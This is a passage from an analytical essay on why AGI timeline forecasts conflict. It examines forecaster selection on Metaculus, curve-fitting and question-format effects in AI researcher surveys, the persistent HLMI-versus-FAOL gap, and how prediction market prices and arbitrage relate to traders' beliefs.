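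More forecasters reduce this noise but don't correct for selection. With the shares in the opening example, ten million forecasters would still produce averages of 45% and 50%. Survey organisers can assign people to questions at random, which leaves only the noise, but Metaculus forecasters choose which questions to answer.

### Pool sizes on the AGI questions

The number of forecasters varies widely between linked questions. These are the counts Metaculus displayed in October 2026, with the largest share of weight each question could have in common with the weak AI question if all forecasters had equal weight.

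| Question | Forecasters | Largest possible *s* with the weak AI question |
|---|---|---|
| First weakly general AI | 1,800 | |
| First general AI system | 1,900 | 95% |
| Months from weak AGI to superintelligence | 357 | 20% |
| Humans extinct five years after AGI | 168 | 9% |
| First AGI from a for-profit corporation | 129 | 7% |
| First AGI from a government project | 97 | 5% |
| US employment ratio five years after AGI | 28 | 2% |
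| Deaths from infectious disease five years after AGI | 14 | 1% |

Metaculus rounds the largest counts, so the 95% is approximate. The two questions about who will build the first AGI also drew different groups of forecasters. At least 32 people forecast on the for-profit corporation question but not on the government project question, so *s* is at most 75% for that pair if forecasters are weighted equally.

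The pools of forecasters grow at different rates. Metaculus reported 1,499 forecasters on the general AI question in February 2025 and 1,674 on the weak question in August 2025. By June 2026, the general AI question had about 1,900 and the weak question only about 1,700. The periods differ, but the general AI question may have drawn more newcomers. Recency weighting gives newcomers far more influence than their share of the pool.

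The gap question opened after the two main ones and has always had fewer forecasters. The Metaculus user casens posted it as *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), almost two years after the weak AI question opened. It had 332 forecasters in October 2025 and gained only 25 in the next year. Metaculus also lists it under an essay contest on AI progress and a series on the outcomes of AGI, so people who follow those projects are probably more likely to see it than casual visitors are. They may also have different views about superintelligence, which would be another reason not to expect 28.1 months to match the difference between the main questions' medians.

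A question's format also affects who answers it. Among Metaculus questions from 2019 and 2020, the median yes/no question had 75 forecasters, compared with 38 for the median question with a numerical or date answer. A yes/no question on AGI by 2030 may therefore attract people who never fill in a distribution for the matching date question.

### Why people answer some questions and not others

Interest in the subject is probably the main reason people forecast on some questions and not others. Metaculus members can vote for questions they find interesting, and the number of votes a question gets correlates closely with its number of forecasters. Several of the most popular resolved questions have been about AI milestones, and others have been about elections and Covid.

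Scoring can also influence which questions people answer. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved that someone who wants a low (good) average Brier score should skip some questions even if they know the exact probability. Forecasting an event's true probability *q* gives an expected score of *q*(1 − *q*), so someone whose average is 0.09 should expect to worsen it by forecasting any event with a probability between 10% and 90%.

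If people behaved this way, yes/no questions with different deadlines would attract different forecasters. A member who gives AGI 3% by 2027 and 40% by 2030 would answer the 2027 question, with an expected score of 0.03, but skip the 2030 one, with an expected score of 0.24. A sceptic who gives 1% and 5% would answer both. The 2030 aggregate would then include the sceptic's 5% but not the other member's 40%.

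Metaculus doesn't use this scoring system, and its incentives have often favoured answering more questions. According to Metaculus, its old points and its newer Baseline Accuracy medals "reward predicting many questions", while its Peer Accuracy medals are for people who focus on fewer. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the Peer score compares a forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question. When Metaculus tried ranking members by their average Peer score, the winners had forecast fewer than five questions and been lucky. When it set a minimum of 30 questions, the winners had forecast between 30 and 40.

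These rewards are weak on the AGI questions because scores arrive only when a question resolves, and both main questions can stay open until about 2200. A member who thinks weakly general AI will arrive next year can expect a score soon, while a sceptic may expect to wait decades. If scores motivate people, they should attract optimists more than sceptics, especially on the milestones that optimists expect first. Scoring would therefore tend to move the weak question's aggregate towards earlier dates more than the general question's, which makes a reversal less likely.

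Good forecasters also tend to answer more questions than bad ones, according to *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, 2017), which modelled people's choice of questions as well as their forecasts. An obscure question with 100 forecasters may therefore have a higher proportion of skilled regulars than a famous one with 1,800. That would help explain why small pools on Metaculus have often done surprisingly well.

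### Copying the displayed median

People can forecast on a question without having a view on it. Sempere and Lawsen show that if a site scores people against the average score of the other forecasters, copying the average forecast is never worse than leaving the question blank. Suppose two people give 90% and 10%. Their squared errors average 0.41 whichever way the question resolves, while someone who copies their average of 50% has an error of 0.25. The proof doesn't strictly apply to Metaculus, which displays a weighted median, but copying seems to have worked there too. One of the two authors, then a top-50 Metaculus forecaster, thought that someone who always copied the median could reach the top 100 within a few months of joining.

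Copying group averages can turn an aggregation artifact into a real inconsistency. In the opening example, every forecaster was coherent until a newcomer copied both averages, giving 45% to weak AGI and 50% to strong AGI. The copied forecasts also help keep the contradiction in the averages until other members update.

Metaculus hides the community median for a time at the start of tournament questions so that forecasters "can't piggy-back on the work of others". This doesn't prevent copying on the two main AGI questions, whose medians have been visible for years.

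Forecasters seem to copy the median less often than the incentives would suggest. If many newcomers copied it, the middle half of the forecasts would cover a narrower range as a question gained forecasters. On several hundred resolved Metaculus questions, that range was about 22 percentage points wide with four forecasters and 21 with 32. Members do choose the exact median unusually often, even after accounting for their preference for multiples of five. But those questions all resolved within a year, and people may copy more on AGI dates, which are hard to think about and take a long time to score.

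### Does a larger pool forecast better?

On 626 Metaculus yes/no questions with horizons of less than a year, Brier scores measured a quarter of the way through each question's life were about 0.012 lower (better) for each doubling in the number of forecasters. The 95% confidence interval runs from an improvement of 0.026 to a worsening of 0.002, so the data are also consistent with no effect. The average score was 0.196 for questions with two to seven forecasters and 0.150 for those with 128 to 181.

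Popular questions may be easier, so this comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of a large pool. A better test takes one question with many forecasters and recalculates the median for random samples of different sizes. On questions with at least 150 forecasters, larger samples did better on average, and the variation between samples fell quickly up to about 30 people and slowly after that. Even this test favours large samples, because small ones often miss the newest forecasts, which are based on more information.

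This evidence suggests that 357 people should forecast nearly as well as 1,800 if both groups come from the same population, so the makeup of a group probably matters more than its size. The samples came from people who had already chosen to answer each question, so the test doesn't cover cases where publicity brings in a different crowd. The evidence also comes from yes/no questions that resolved quickly, whereas no AGI date question has resolved yet.

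### The missing overlap data

Metaculus doesn't publish how many people have answered both of its main AGI questions. According to its developer notes, its API lists the number of forecasters and the recency-weighted aggregate for each question separately. Given these counts, the two groups of forecasters could overlap almost completely or not at all.

The pools very likely share some forecasters, because the question titles are nearly identical, the pools are about the same size, and the questions often appear next to each other in lists. The gap question mentions weak AGI in its title, so many of its 357 forecasters have probably answered the weak AI question as well. These are guesses about the number of shared forecasters, but the limit on reversals depends on shared weight.

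Calculating *s* requires the time of each member's latest forecast on both questions. According to a comment on *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, Metaculus gives user-level data to researchers who ask. A researcher could then rank the forecasts on each question by time, apply the weighting formula, and add up the smaller of each person's two weights. On a question with 1,800 forecasters, the newest 186 forecasts hold 90% of the weight, so *s* depends almost entirely on whether the same few hundred people have recently updated their forecasts on both questions.

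## Expert surveys: one set of answers, several dates

Metaculus members choose which questions to answer, but survey organisers can assign questions at random. If two linked questions go to random subsets of the same group, a large difference between the answers can't come from who answered. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Each time, its two questions about when machines will outperform people at everything produced dates more than fifty years apart. The published dates also depend on how analysts combine the answers.

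### From three answers to a curve

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. In one question, respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, regardless of whether anyone would adopt it and assuming that science continued without major disruption. HLMI exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

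Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the probability that HLMI would be feasible reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person therefore supplied three points on a cumulative probability curve.

The analysts then fitted a full curve to each respondent's points. The respondents never saw these curves. The analysts used the gamma distribution, a family of lopsided curves with a long tail of late dates. Two numbers determine a gamma curve: its shape, which controls how lopsided it is, and its scale, which stretches it along the time axis. For each respondent, the analysts chose the shape and scale that minimised the sum of squared differences between the curve's probabilities and the respondent's.

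A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points. If someone gives a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, the best-fitting gamma curve gives about 14%, 47% and 95% at those times, and its median is 21 years instead of 20.

Finally, the analysts averaged everyone's cumulative probabilities at each date, so the published curve is a mixture of individual forecasts. For HLMI, the curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

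Tom Adamczewski re-analysed the same answers for AI Impacts in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) and found that some of the gamma curves fitted very poorly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, but the combined curve barely changed, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable.

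A gamma curve also reaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent the view that machines may never do every task. When respondents wrote "never" or "infinity", the analysts entered 100 million years. Grace and colleagues report that the choice of this number made no difference to their results, but it would matter a great deal if they averaged years instead of probabilities. In one group of respondents, the median estimate of the time until a 50% chance of automating every occupation was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years. Fewer than one "never" per hundred answers is enough to produce that mean.

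### The median-parameters method

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, combined their respondents' curves differently. They fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, then drew one curve using the median shape parameter and the median scale parameter. They cite evidence that this method forecasts more accurately than averaging probabilities, and add that it is simpler to compute and less sensitive to outliers.

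The resulting curve can be unlike anyone's forecast. Here are three invented respondents.

| | Shape | Scale | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 1 | 30 years | 21 years away |
| Second respondent | 2 | 50 years | 84 years away |
| Third respondent | 4 | 5 years | 18 years away |
| Median parameters | 2 | 30 years | 50 years away |

The group's curve takes its shape from the second respondent's curve and its scale from the first's. Its median is 50 years away, although two of the three respondents expect the milestone within about 21 years. The mixture's median is 27 years away, and the median of the three respondents' medians is 21 years away.

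The methods have differed much less on real survey answers. Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2019 about human-level machine intelligence, a slightly easier milestone than HLMI, and their median-parameters method gave a 50% date of 2060. Averaging the probabilities gave almost the same date, although the median-parameters curve was steeper and so showed less uncertainty. Their method gave 2058 for HLMI on the answers from the 2016 AI Impacts survey, while Grace and colleagues got 2061 by averaging probabilities.

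The median-parameters method also preserves the ordering constraint if each respondent's fitted curves are in order. One gamma curve lies on or below another at every date only if its shape and scale are both at least as large. A smaller shape would put it above the other curve at the very earliest dates, and a smaller scale would put it above at the very latest. If every respondent's shape and scale are at least as large for the harder milestone, the median shape and scale are too.

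### Combining tasks and occupations

The AI Impacts surveys also included a question about "full automation of labor" (FAOL). An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives when every occupation is fully automatable. In the 2023 mixture, the probability of FAOL reached 50% in 2116, 69 years later than the probability of HLMI did.

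Adamczewski thinks the two questions are similar enough to treat as two framings of one question. He combined the answers to both, giving each question equal weight, and took the median probability at each date instead of the average. The table gives the dates at which each combined curve reaches 20%, 50% and 80%.

| 2023 answers | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
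| FAOL, average of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's version of the FAOL average reaches 50% in 2110, while the original analysis gives 2116. This difference is much smaller than the gap between any two rows of the table.

An average of individual forecasts tends to level off later than a median curve. This helps explain why the 80% date for both questions together is earlier than the average's 80% date for either question alone.

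The answers about FAOL were also polarised. For 2080 and 2100, one large group gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near 100%. Adamczewski is very unsure whether the median is better than the average here. He chose it mainly because taking the median of the probabilities gives the same result as taking the median of the dates. He suspected that this was a theorem but had no proof. The argument about median dates above proves it for any odd number of equally weighted people.

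He publishes one combined date because he thinks readers would otherwise pick the one they like. Of 20 articles citing the 2023 survey, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, none gave only the FAOL date, and 13 gave neither. But a combined date of 2073 isn't a forecast of either milestone as the respondents read it, and it hides the disagreement between the two sets of answers. It is better to report both dates together.

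### A gap that has lasted for four surveys

The gap between the two milestones has appeared in every survey.

| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from a survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026, more than 18 months after collecting the answers. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. AI Impacts still couldn't fully explain the gap. It also thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which it drew its sample.

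The gap is surprising because the forecasts put FAOL later than HLMI. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should also be able to do every occupation. HLMI therefore seems to imply FAOL, and under the ordering constraint FAOL should come no later than HLMI.

The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) includes a third estimate from the 2023 survey. Respondents estimated how much of the way to human-level performance their own area had come since they started working in it. Extrapolating at the same rate gives a median of 19 years, which is close to the 24 years until the 50% date for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. The extrapolation is crude and covers only one area of AI per person, but it suggests that the FAOL date is the outlier.

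### What random assignment rules out

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents different versions of questions on the same topic, and they describe HLMI and FAOL as two framings of one question about machines outperforming people at everything. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL one. Together these make up 2,488 of the 2,778 respondents, which is consistent with each person being randomly assigned one of the two questions.

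With random assignment, the two groups' views should differ only by sampling noise. Among respondents who gave probabilities for fixed periods, the average chance of arrival within 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. If about half of each group answered in this format, the standard error of the difference is at most 2.3 percentage points. The actual difference of 22 points is almost ten times as large.

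People could still have selected themselves by skipping a question after seeing it, but over 90% of those who saw each question answered it. Even if a tenth of each group skipped, and everyone who skipped the FAOL question would have answered 100% and everyone who skipped the HLMI question 0%, the averages including those answers would be 21% for FAOL and 31% for HLMI, still in the wrong order.

Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part in 2023. If those who declined have different views, both dates could be wrong. But this can't explain the gap between the dates, because researchers decided whether to take part before they were randomly assigned a question.

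The combining rule can't explain the gap either. The analysts used the same rule for both questions, and both the average and the median keep the milestones in order when each forecaster does. The gap also appears in the raw answers, before any fitting or averaging. Among respondents who answered with years, the median 50% point was 20 years away for HLMI and 70 years away for FAOL. The choice of rule affects the size of the gap, but the gap itself comes from the respondents' answers.

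### What could explain the gap

Some of the remaining explanations concern differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so respondents who feared a war or a pandemic could have given FAOL a lower probability. But the average ten-year forecasts were 18.3% for HLMI and 6.0% for FAOL. If respondents otherwise saw the two milestones as the same event, they would need to give roughly a two-in-three chance to a disruption that prevented FAOL within the next ten years, and few researchers can have thought disruption so likely.

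The questions before FAOL may have mattered more. AI Impacts first asked these respondents when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It then asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Having just thought of a very hard case, they would probably give a later date for "all occupations". AI Impacts didn't ask the HLMI respondents for the hardest task, so they may have pictured a more typical one.

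Respondents may also have thought the two questions were about different things. Grace and colleagues suggest that people may associate occupations, more than tasks, with physical work. They also suggest that some respondents may have taken FAOL to require that employers actually adopt the machines, although the question included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Even a review of AGI forecasts, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment".

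Forecasts from the XPT, a tournament on existential risks, also varied greatly with the wording. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the tournament's superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060. In a follow-up survey, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, using a definition that included cheap AI systems able to substitute fully for human labour. Unlike the AI Impacts questions, these two were asked at different stages of one project, so some of the difference could reflect changes of mind or different respondents.

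The last possibility is that many respondents are inconsistent. If nobody answered both questions, contradictions can't be observed directly, but random assignment makes it possible to estimate how many people would have contradicted themselves if asked both. The average chance of HLMI within 40 years was 54.6%. The average chance of FAOL within 50 years was 24.7%, so the average for FAOL within 40 years can't have been higher than that. Across the whole population, the average 40-year forecast was therefore at least about 30 points higher for HLMI than for FAOL.

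A researcher who respects the ordering constraint contributes zero or less to that difference, and nobody can contribute more than 100 points. So at least 30% of the researchers, give or take a few points of sampling noise, would have given HLMI a higher probability than FAOL if they had answered both questions separately. Some of them were inconsistent, while others took the two questions to be about different events.

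To find out how many respondents belong to each group, AI Impacts could ask some of them both questions side by side and have them explain any difference between their answers. It could also remove the disruption clause from the HLMI question, or the list of occupations from the FAOL question, for randomly chosen respondents. If the gap shrank without the list, for example, the list would be part of the cause.

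Some inconsistencies occur within one person's answers. In the 2023 survey, 196 people gave at least one forecast in which the probability of a milestone fell over time, which is impossible for a cumulative probability. The analysts removed those answers, so they don't affect the published dates. Zhang and colleagues removed 12 respondents for the same reason.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

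The two question formats, a year for each fixed probability or a probability for each fixed number of years, also give very different results. In 2023, the 50% date for HLMI was about 2040 (17 years away) among people who gave years and about 2057 (34 years away) among people who gave probabilities. Grace and colleagues weighted the two formats equally to get the headline date of 2047.

The respondents' raw answers show the same effect.

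| Median answers about HLMI in 2023 | |
|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% |

The argument about median dates implies that the median probability should reach 50% at the median of the respondents' 50% dates. That point is 20 years away in the first three rows and 40 years away in the last three. AI Impacts assigned people to the two formats at random, in equal numbers, so differences between the pools can't explain the gap. The combining rule can't explain it either, because these are medians of unprocessed answers. The format affects how respondents express their beliefs, to the extent that they have settled ones.

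The effect extends beyond HLMI. Respondents asked for the probability that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 gave a median of 50%. Of those asked instead for the year when that probability would reach 50%, about 85% gave a year before 2043. Zhang and colleagues also found the effect in their 2019 survey, where asking for years shortened the timelines by 57%.

Nobody knows which format gives more accurate forecasts of AGI, so an equal split is a compromise. Dates from two surveys are comparable only if both use the same mix. In 2023 the two formats gave dates 17 years apart, a larger gap than the 13-year shift in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023. But the formats didn't cause that shift, since even the later of the two 2023 dates was less than 37 years away, the combined forecast in 2022.

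A forecasting site can have the same problem even if it aggregates forecasts correctly. A yes/no question with a deadline resembles the format that asks for a probability within a fixed period, while a question that asks for a median year resembles the other format. If people respond as the researchers did, the yes/no question will suggest a later date even when the same people answer both. Date questions on Metaculus may be less affected, because forecasters adjust a whole curve and can check both its median and its probability at a given date.

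### A median that assumes AGI arrives

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that split the question of when AGI will arrive into two parts. The institute first asked its panel members for the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It then asked them for the year in which this would happen, if it does.

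The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability of agreement before 2100. If agreement is reached by then, the experts' median dates were 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2065 for a 75% chance. Superforecasters also gave 80%, but their date for a 50% chance was 2047.

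For one person who holds both views, the chance by 2050 is 80% × 50% = 40%, because there is a 20% chance that agreement doesn't come before 2100. The probabilities for the other dates are also multiplied by 80%. The result is easy to misquote as "experts give a 50% chance of AGI by 2050".

| Date | Chance by then, if agreement comes before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
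| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

This person's unconditional median is the date when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (50% ÷ 80%). If the conditional probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, that date is around 2057, seven years after the conditional median.

The 40% applies to a single person. The Forecasting Research Institute's two figures are medians of separate answers, so multiplying them may not give the panel's median chance of AGI by 2050. It would if the panelists who are most confident that AGI will arrive also expect it soonest, which seems likely.

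AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science, so its dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) are conditional. If someone gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 on that assumption, a 20% chance of a major disruption before then, and no chance of HLMI by 2042 if there is one, their overall probability is 40%.

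## Market prices as aggregates

Surveys and forecasting sites ask people for probabilities and combine them with a formula. In a prediction market, people trade contracts instead, and the price serves as the group's forecast. A typical contract has a YES side, which pays $1 if the event happens, and a NO side, which pays $1 if it doesn't. One YES and one NO together always pay $1, so if YES costs 30 cents, NO costs 70.

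At a price of 30 cents for YES, someone who gives the event a 40% chance expects to gain 10 cents on each YES contract, and someone who gives it 20% expects to gain 10 cents on each NO contract. Buyers of YES push its price up, which makes NO cheaper and attracts more buyers of NO, until traders want equal numbers of YES and NO contracts. How the price relates to the traders' beliefs depends on how much each of them stakes, although many readers would interpret 30 cents as a 30% probability.

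### The price when traders are risk-neutral

Manski (2006), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, analysed risk-neutral traders, who care only about their expected winnings. Each has a fixed budget, is too small to move the price alone, and spends the whole budget on whichever side looks underpriced. If budgets are equal, the price equals the share of traders who give the event a probability higher than the price.

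To derive this, let *π* be the price of YES, let *s* be the share of traders who give the event a probability above *π*, and suppose each trader has a budget of $1.

1. Each trader in the first group buys 1/*π* YES contracts, which comes to *s*/*π* per member of the whole market.
2. Everyone else buys 1/(1 − *π*) NO contracts, which comes to (1 − *s*)/(1 − *π*).
3. Every YES contract needs a matching NO contract, so *s*/*π* = (1 − *s*)/(1 − *π*), and therefore *s* = *π*.

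At a price of 33 cents, a third of the traders think the event's probability is above 33% and two thirds think it is below, so the price is the 67th percentile of their beliefs. The price is the median belief only when it is 50 cents.

Suppose a third of a large group gives AGI by 2030 a 90% chance and the rest give it 40%. At any price between 40 and 90 cents, only a third of the money goes into YES, which isn't enough to hold the price up. The price falls to 40 cents, where the sceptics are indifferent between YES and NO, and enough of them buy YES to balance the market. That price is below the group's average belief, which is 57%.

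Manski also showed that, at a price of *π*, the average belief must lie between *π*² and 2*π* − *π*². The average is lowest when everyone whose belief is below the price gives 0% and everyone else's belief is only just above the price. A price of 50 cents is compatible with any average from 25% to 75%, and a price of 12 cents with any from about 1% to 23%.

If budgets differ, the same equation holds for dollars instead of people, so a trader with $10,000 counts as much as a hundred traders with $100 each. The equilibrium price doesn't change if traders see it and move their beliefs part of the way towards it, because each belief stays on the same side of the price.

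### The reply from Wolfers and Zitzewitz

When a YES contract costs 30 cents, a risk-neutral trader who thinks the probability is 31% bets everything on YES, just like one who thinks it is 99%. In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) instead modelled risk-averse traders, who stake more the further their beliefs are from the price.

Their main case is logarithmic utility, in which an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the wealth. A trader with wealth *y* and belief *q* then buys

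x = y(q − π) / (π(1 − π))

Positive demand means buying YES contracts, and negative demand means buying NO. Demand is proportional to the difference between a trader's belief and the price. Purchases of YES and NO match when these differences, weighted by wealth, cancel out, which happens when the price equals the wealth-weighted average belief. The price for the group above would be 57 cents instead of 40.

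With other attitudes to risk, the price doesn't exactly equal the average belief, but the differences were small in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's simulations. When beliefs were spread evenly over a range of ten percentage points, the price was typically within one point of the average. They call Manski's model "a worst-case scenario".

On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, while polls found that about 62% of the public thought he was the likelier winner. Under a range of assumptions about risk and the shape of the distribution of beliefs, those two numbers imply an average belief between 54% and 59%, close to the contract's price. In a football contest with 1.4 million stated probabilities, market prices were also close to the average belief.

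Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, had independently concluded that both risk aversion and the distribution of beliefs affect the price. In the final version of his paper, Manski accepts the result for logarithmic utility but adds that other forms of risk aversion lead to other relationships between price and beliefs.

The reply is less reassuring for AGI contracts. Wolfers and Zitzewitz say that prices can mislead when they are close to $0 or $1 or when traders' beliefs differ especially widely, and AGI contracts often meet both conditions. Even under logarithmic utility, the weights on traders' beliefs depend on who trades and how much money they have. Two linked contracts with different traders can therefore imply contradictory forecasts, as can two Metaculus questions with different forecasters.

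### Three exclusive outcomes

Suppose a market offers separate contracts on whether the first AGI will come from a company, a government or some other body. Half the traders give these outcomes probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and the other half give them 10%, 80% and 10%. Every trader has the same budget for each contract.

| | Company | Government | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the traders | 80% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
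| Second half | 10% | 80% | 10% | 100% |
| Price with risk-neutral traders | 50¢ | 50¢ | 10¢ | 110¢ |
| Price with logarithmic utility | 45¢ | 45¢ | 10¢ | 100¢ |

With risk-neutral traders, half of the money is on YES for the company contract at any price between 10 and 80 cents, so the price has to be 50 cents. The same is true of the government contract. All the traders agree on 10% for "other". Above 10 cents they would all buy NO, and below it they would all buy YES, so the price settles at 10 cents. The three prices add up to 110 cents, even though each trader's probabilities add up to 100%.

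Medians of exclusive outcomes can total more or less than 100%, but prices in Manski's model can total 100 cents or more but never less, provided the same traders bring the same budgets to every contract. If the prices totaled less, every coherent trader would think at least one outcome was underpriced, because their own probabilities add up to 100%. The shares of traders who think each outcome underpriced would then add up to at least 100%. No price can settle below the share of traders who think it too low, so the prices would total at least 100 cents, a contradiction.

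### How arbitrage removes the excess

Anyone who notices that the YES prices total 110 cents can profit without knowing anything about AGI. Buying NO on all three outcomes costs 50 + 50 + 90 cents, or $1.90. Exactly two of the three NO contracts will pay $1 each, so the buyer receives $2 whatever happens. Profiting from inconsistent prices is called arbitrage. If the YES prices totalled less than $1, the arbitrageur would buy YES on all three outcomes instead.

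These purchases also correct the prices, because buying NO makes YES cheaper. In the example, the profit disappears when the prices reach 45, 45 and 10 cents, which here are also the average beliefs. To move the prices that far, arbitrageurs would have to put in about 13 cents for every dollar the other traders have staked.

Arbitrage can enforce the ordering constraint too. If YES on "AGI before 2028" cost 10 cents and YES on "AGI before 2027" cost 15, a trader could buy YES on the 2028 contract for 10 cents and NO on the 2027 contract for 85. At least one of the two is certain to pay, so the trader spends 95 cents to receive at least $1. Metaculus has no such mechanism, since nobody there can take the other side of a forecast.

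### What limits arbitrage

The ten-cent profit in the example has to cover the cost of three trades. A charge of three cents per contract would take nine of the ten cents. The trades also don't happen simultaneously, so the third NO contract may become more expensive after someone has bought the first two.

Settlement time matters more for AGI contracts. Turning $1.90 into $2 is a return of about 5%, so an investor who can earn 4% a year elsewhere would want the money back within about 16 months. If the contracts didn't settle until the end of 2029, a little over three years from October 2026, this investor would buy the three NO contracts only if the YES prices totalled more than about 124 cents, and the three YES contracts only if those prices totalled less than about 88 cents. Any total between those two figures could persist, even without fees.

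Delay also distorts single prices. In 2025, a contract on the prediction market Polymarket asked whether Jesus Christ would return that year. For months, NO cost about 96 cents. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, attribute this price to the cost of locking up money. Spending $1,000 on NO would earn about 4.2%, but only after most of a year. A reader who took the 4-cent YES price literally would have thought traders gave the event a 4% chance.

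In data on nearly certain Polymarket contracts, prices understated the eventual outcome more when settlement was further away. Allowing for the cost of waiting removed 48% to 88% of this effect, depending on how that cost was estimated, though it can't be fully separated from doubts about the outcome. By the same reasoning, someone who was sure that no AGI would arrive by the end of 2029 and wanted a 4% return would pay only about 88 cents for NO, and so would never push YES below about 12 cents.

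Platforms have reduced this problem in several ways. Kalshi, a US exchange, pays interest on the money behind open positions, and Polymarket pays 4% a year on some long-dated ones. On many Polymarket events where only one of several outcomes can happen, traders can exchange a complete set of NO contracts for cash immediately. If the YES prices added up to 110 cents, an arbitrageur would gain ten cents at once. Polymarket has no similar exchange for YES contracts, so someone who buys a complete set for less than $1 has to wait for settlement.

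### Measured arbitrage

Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, used this difference to test whether waiting for settlement matters. They reconstructed Polymarket's order books, the lists of offers to buy and sell, for sampled hours in April and May 2026. They found 2,098 episodes of mispricing in the direction where traders must wait for settlement to get cash, and 36 in the direction where they can get it sooner.

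Profits followed the same pattern. Traders made an estimated $1.09 million from strategies that used the exchange and only $32,000 by assembling complete sets to hold until settlement. Of the 624 mispricings that Gebele and colleagues tracked over an hour, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes. Among the rest, the typical mispricing in the direction without an exchange disappeared in 16 seconds.

An earlier study, *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025), found far larger profits. It estimated that traders had extracted $39.6 million through arbitrage on Polymarket contracts that settled between April 2024 and April 2025. Of 1,578 markets with several mutually exclusive outcomes, 662 had at some point offered a profit of at least five cents on the dollar.

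| Source of profit | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| YES and NO on the same outcome not adding up to $1 | $10.6 million |
| Buying NO across several exclusive outcomes | $17.3 million |
| Buying YES across several exclusive outcomes | $11.1 million |
| Selling YES or NO across several exclusive outcomes | $0.6 million |
| Logically linked but separate markets | about $95,000 |

Buying NO is profitable when the YES prices add up to more than $1, as in the three-outcome example. The larger profit from that strategy fits Manski's model, but it could also have come from traders' reluctance to lock up money in NO contracts.

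Gebele and colleagues applied stricter criteria to the same twelve months and found $291,424 in arbitrage profit. They counted a profit only if the trader used Polymarket's exchange within about ten seconds of buying the contracts, or assembled a complete set within ten minutes, so they missed slower arbitrage. Saguillo and colleagues treated purchases up to about an hour apart as one strategy and allowed traders to leave out unlikely outcomes. Their larger figure probably includes ordinary bets that turned out well, because someone who buys several outcomes over an hour while prices move may never have had a riskless profit available.

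The stricter study also excluded gaps between YES and NO on the same outcome, because Polymarket keeps a single list of offers for both sides. In a week of data, the two sides matched exactly except for 20 isolated errors in the data feed.

The case in the last row of the table most resembles AGI forecasting, where contradictions usually arise between separate questions. Saguillo and colleagues used a language model to search for logical links among contracts on the 2024 US election. After checking the results by hand, they kept 13 linked pairs. Mispricings in these pairs mostly appeared when trading was light, and the largest available profit averaged around $100.

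### Different platforms

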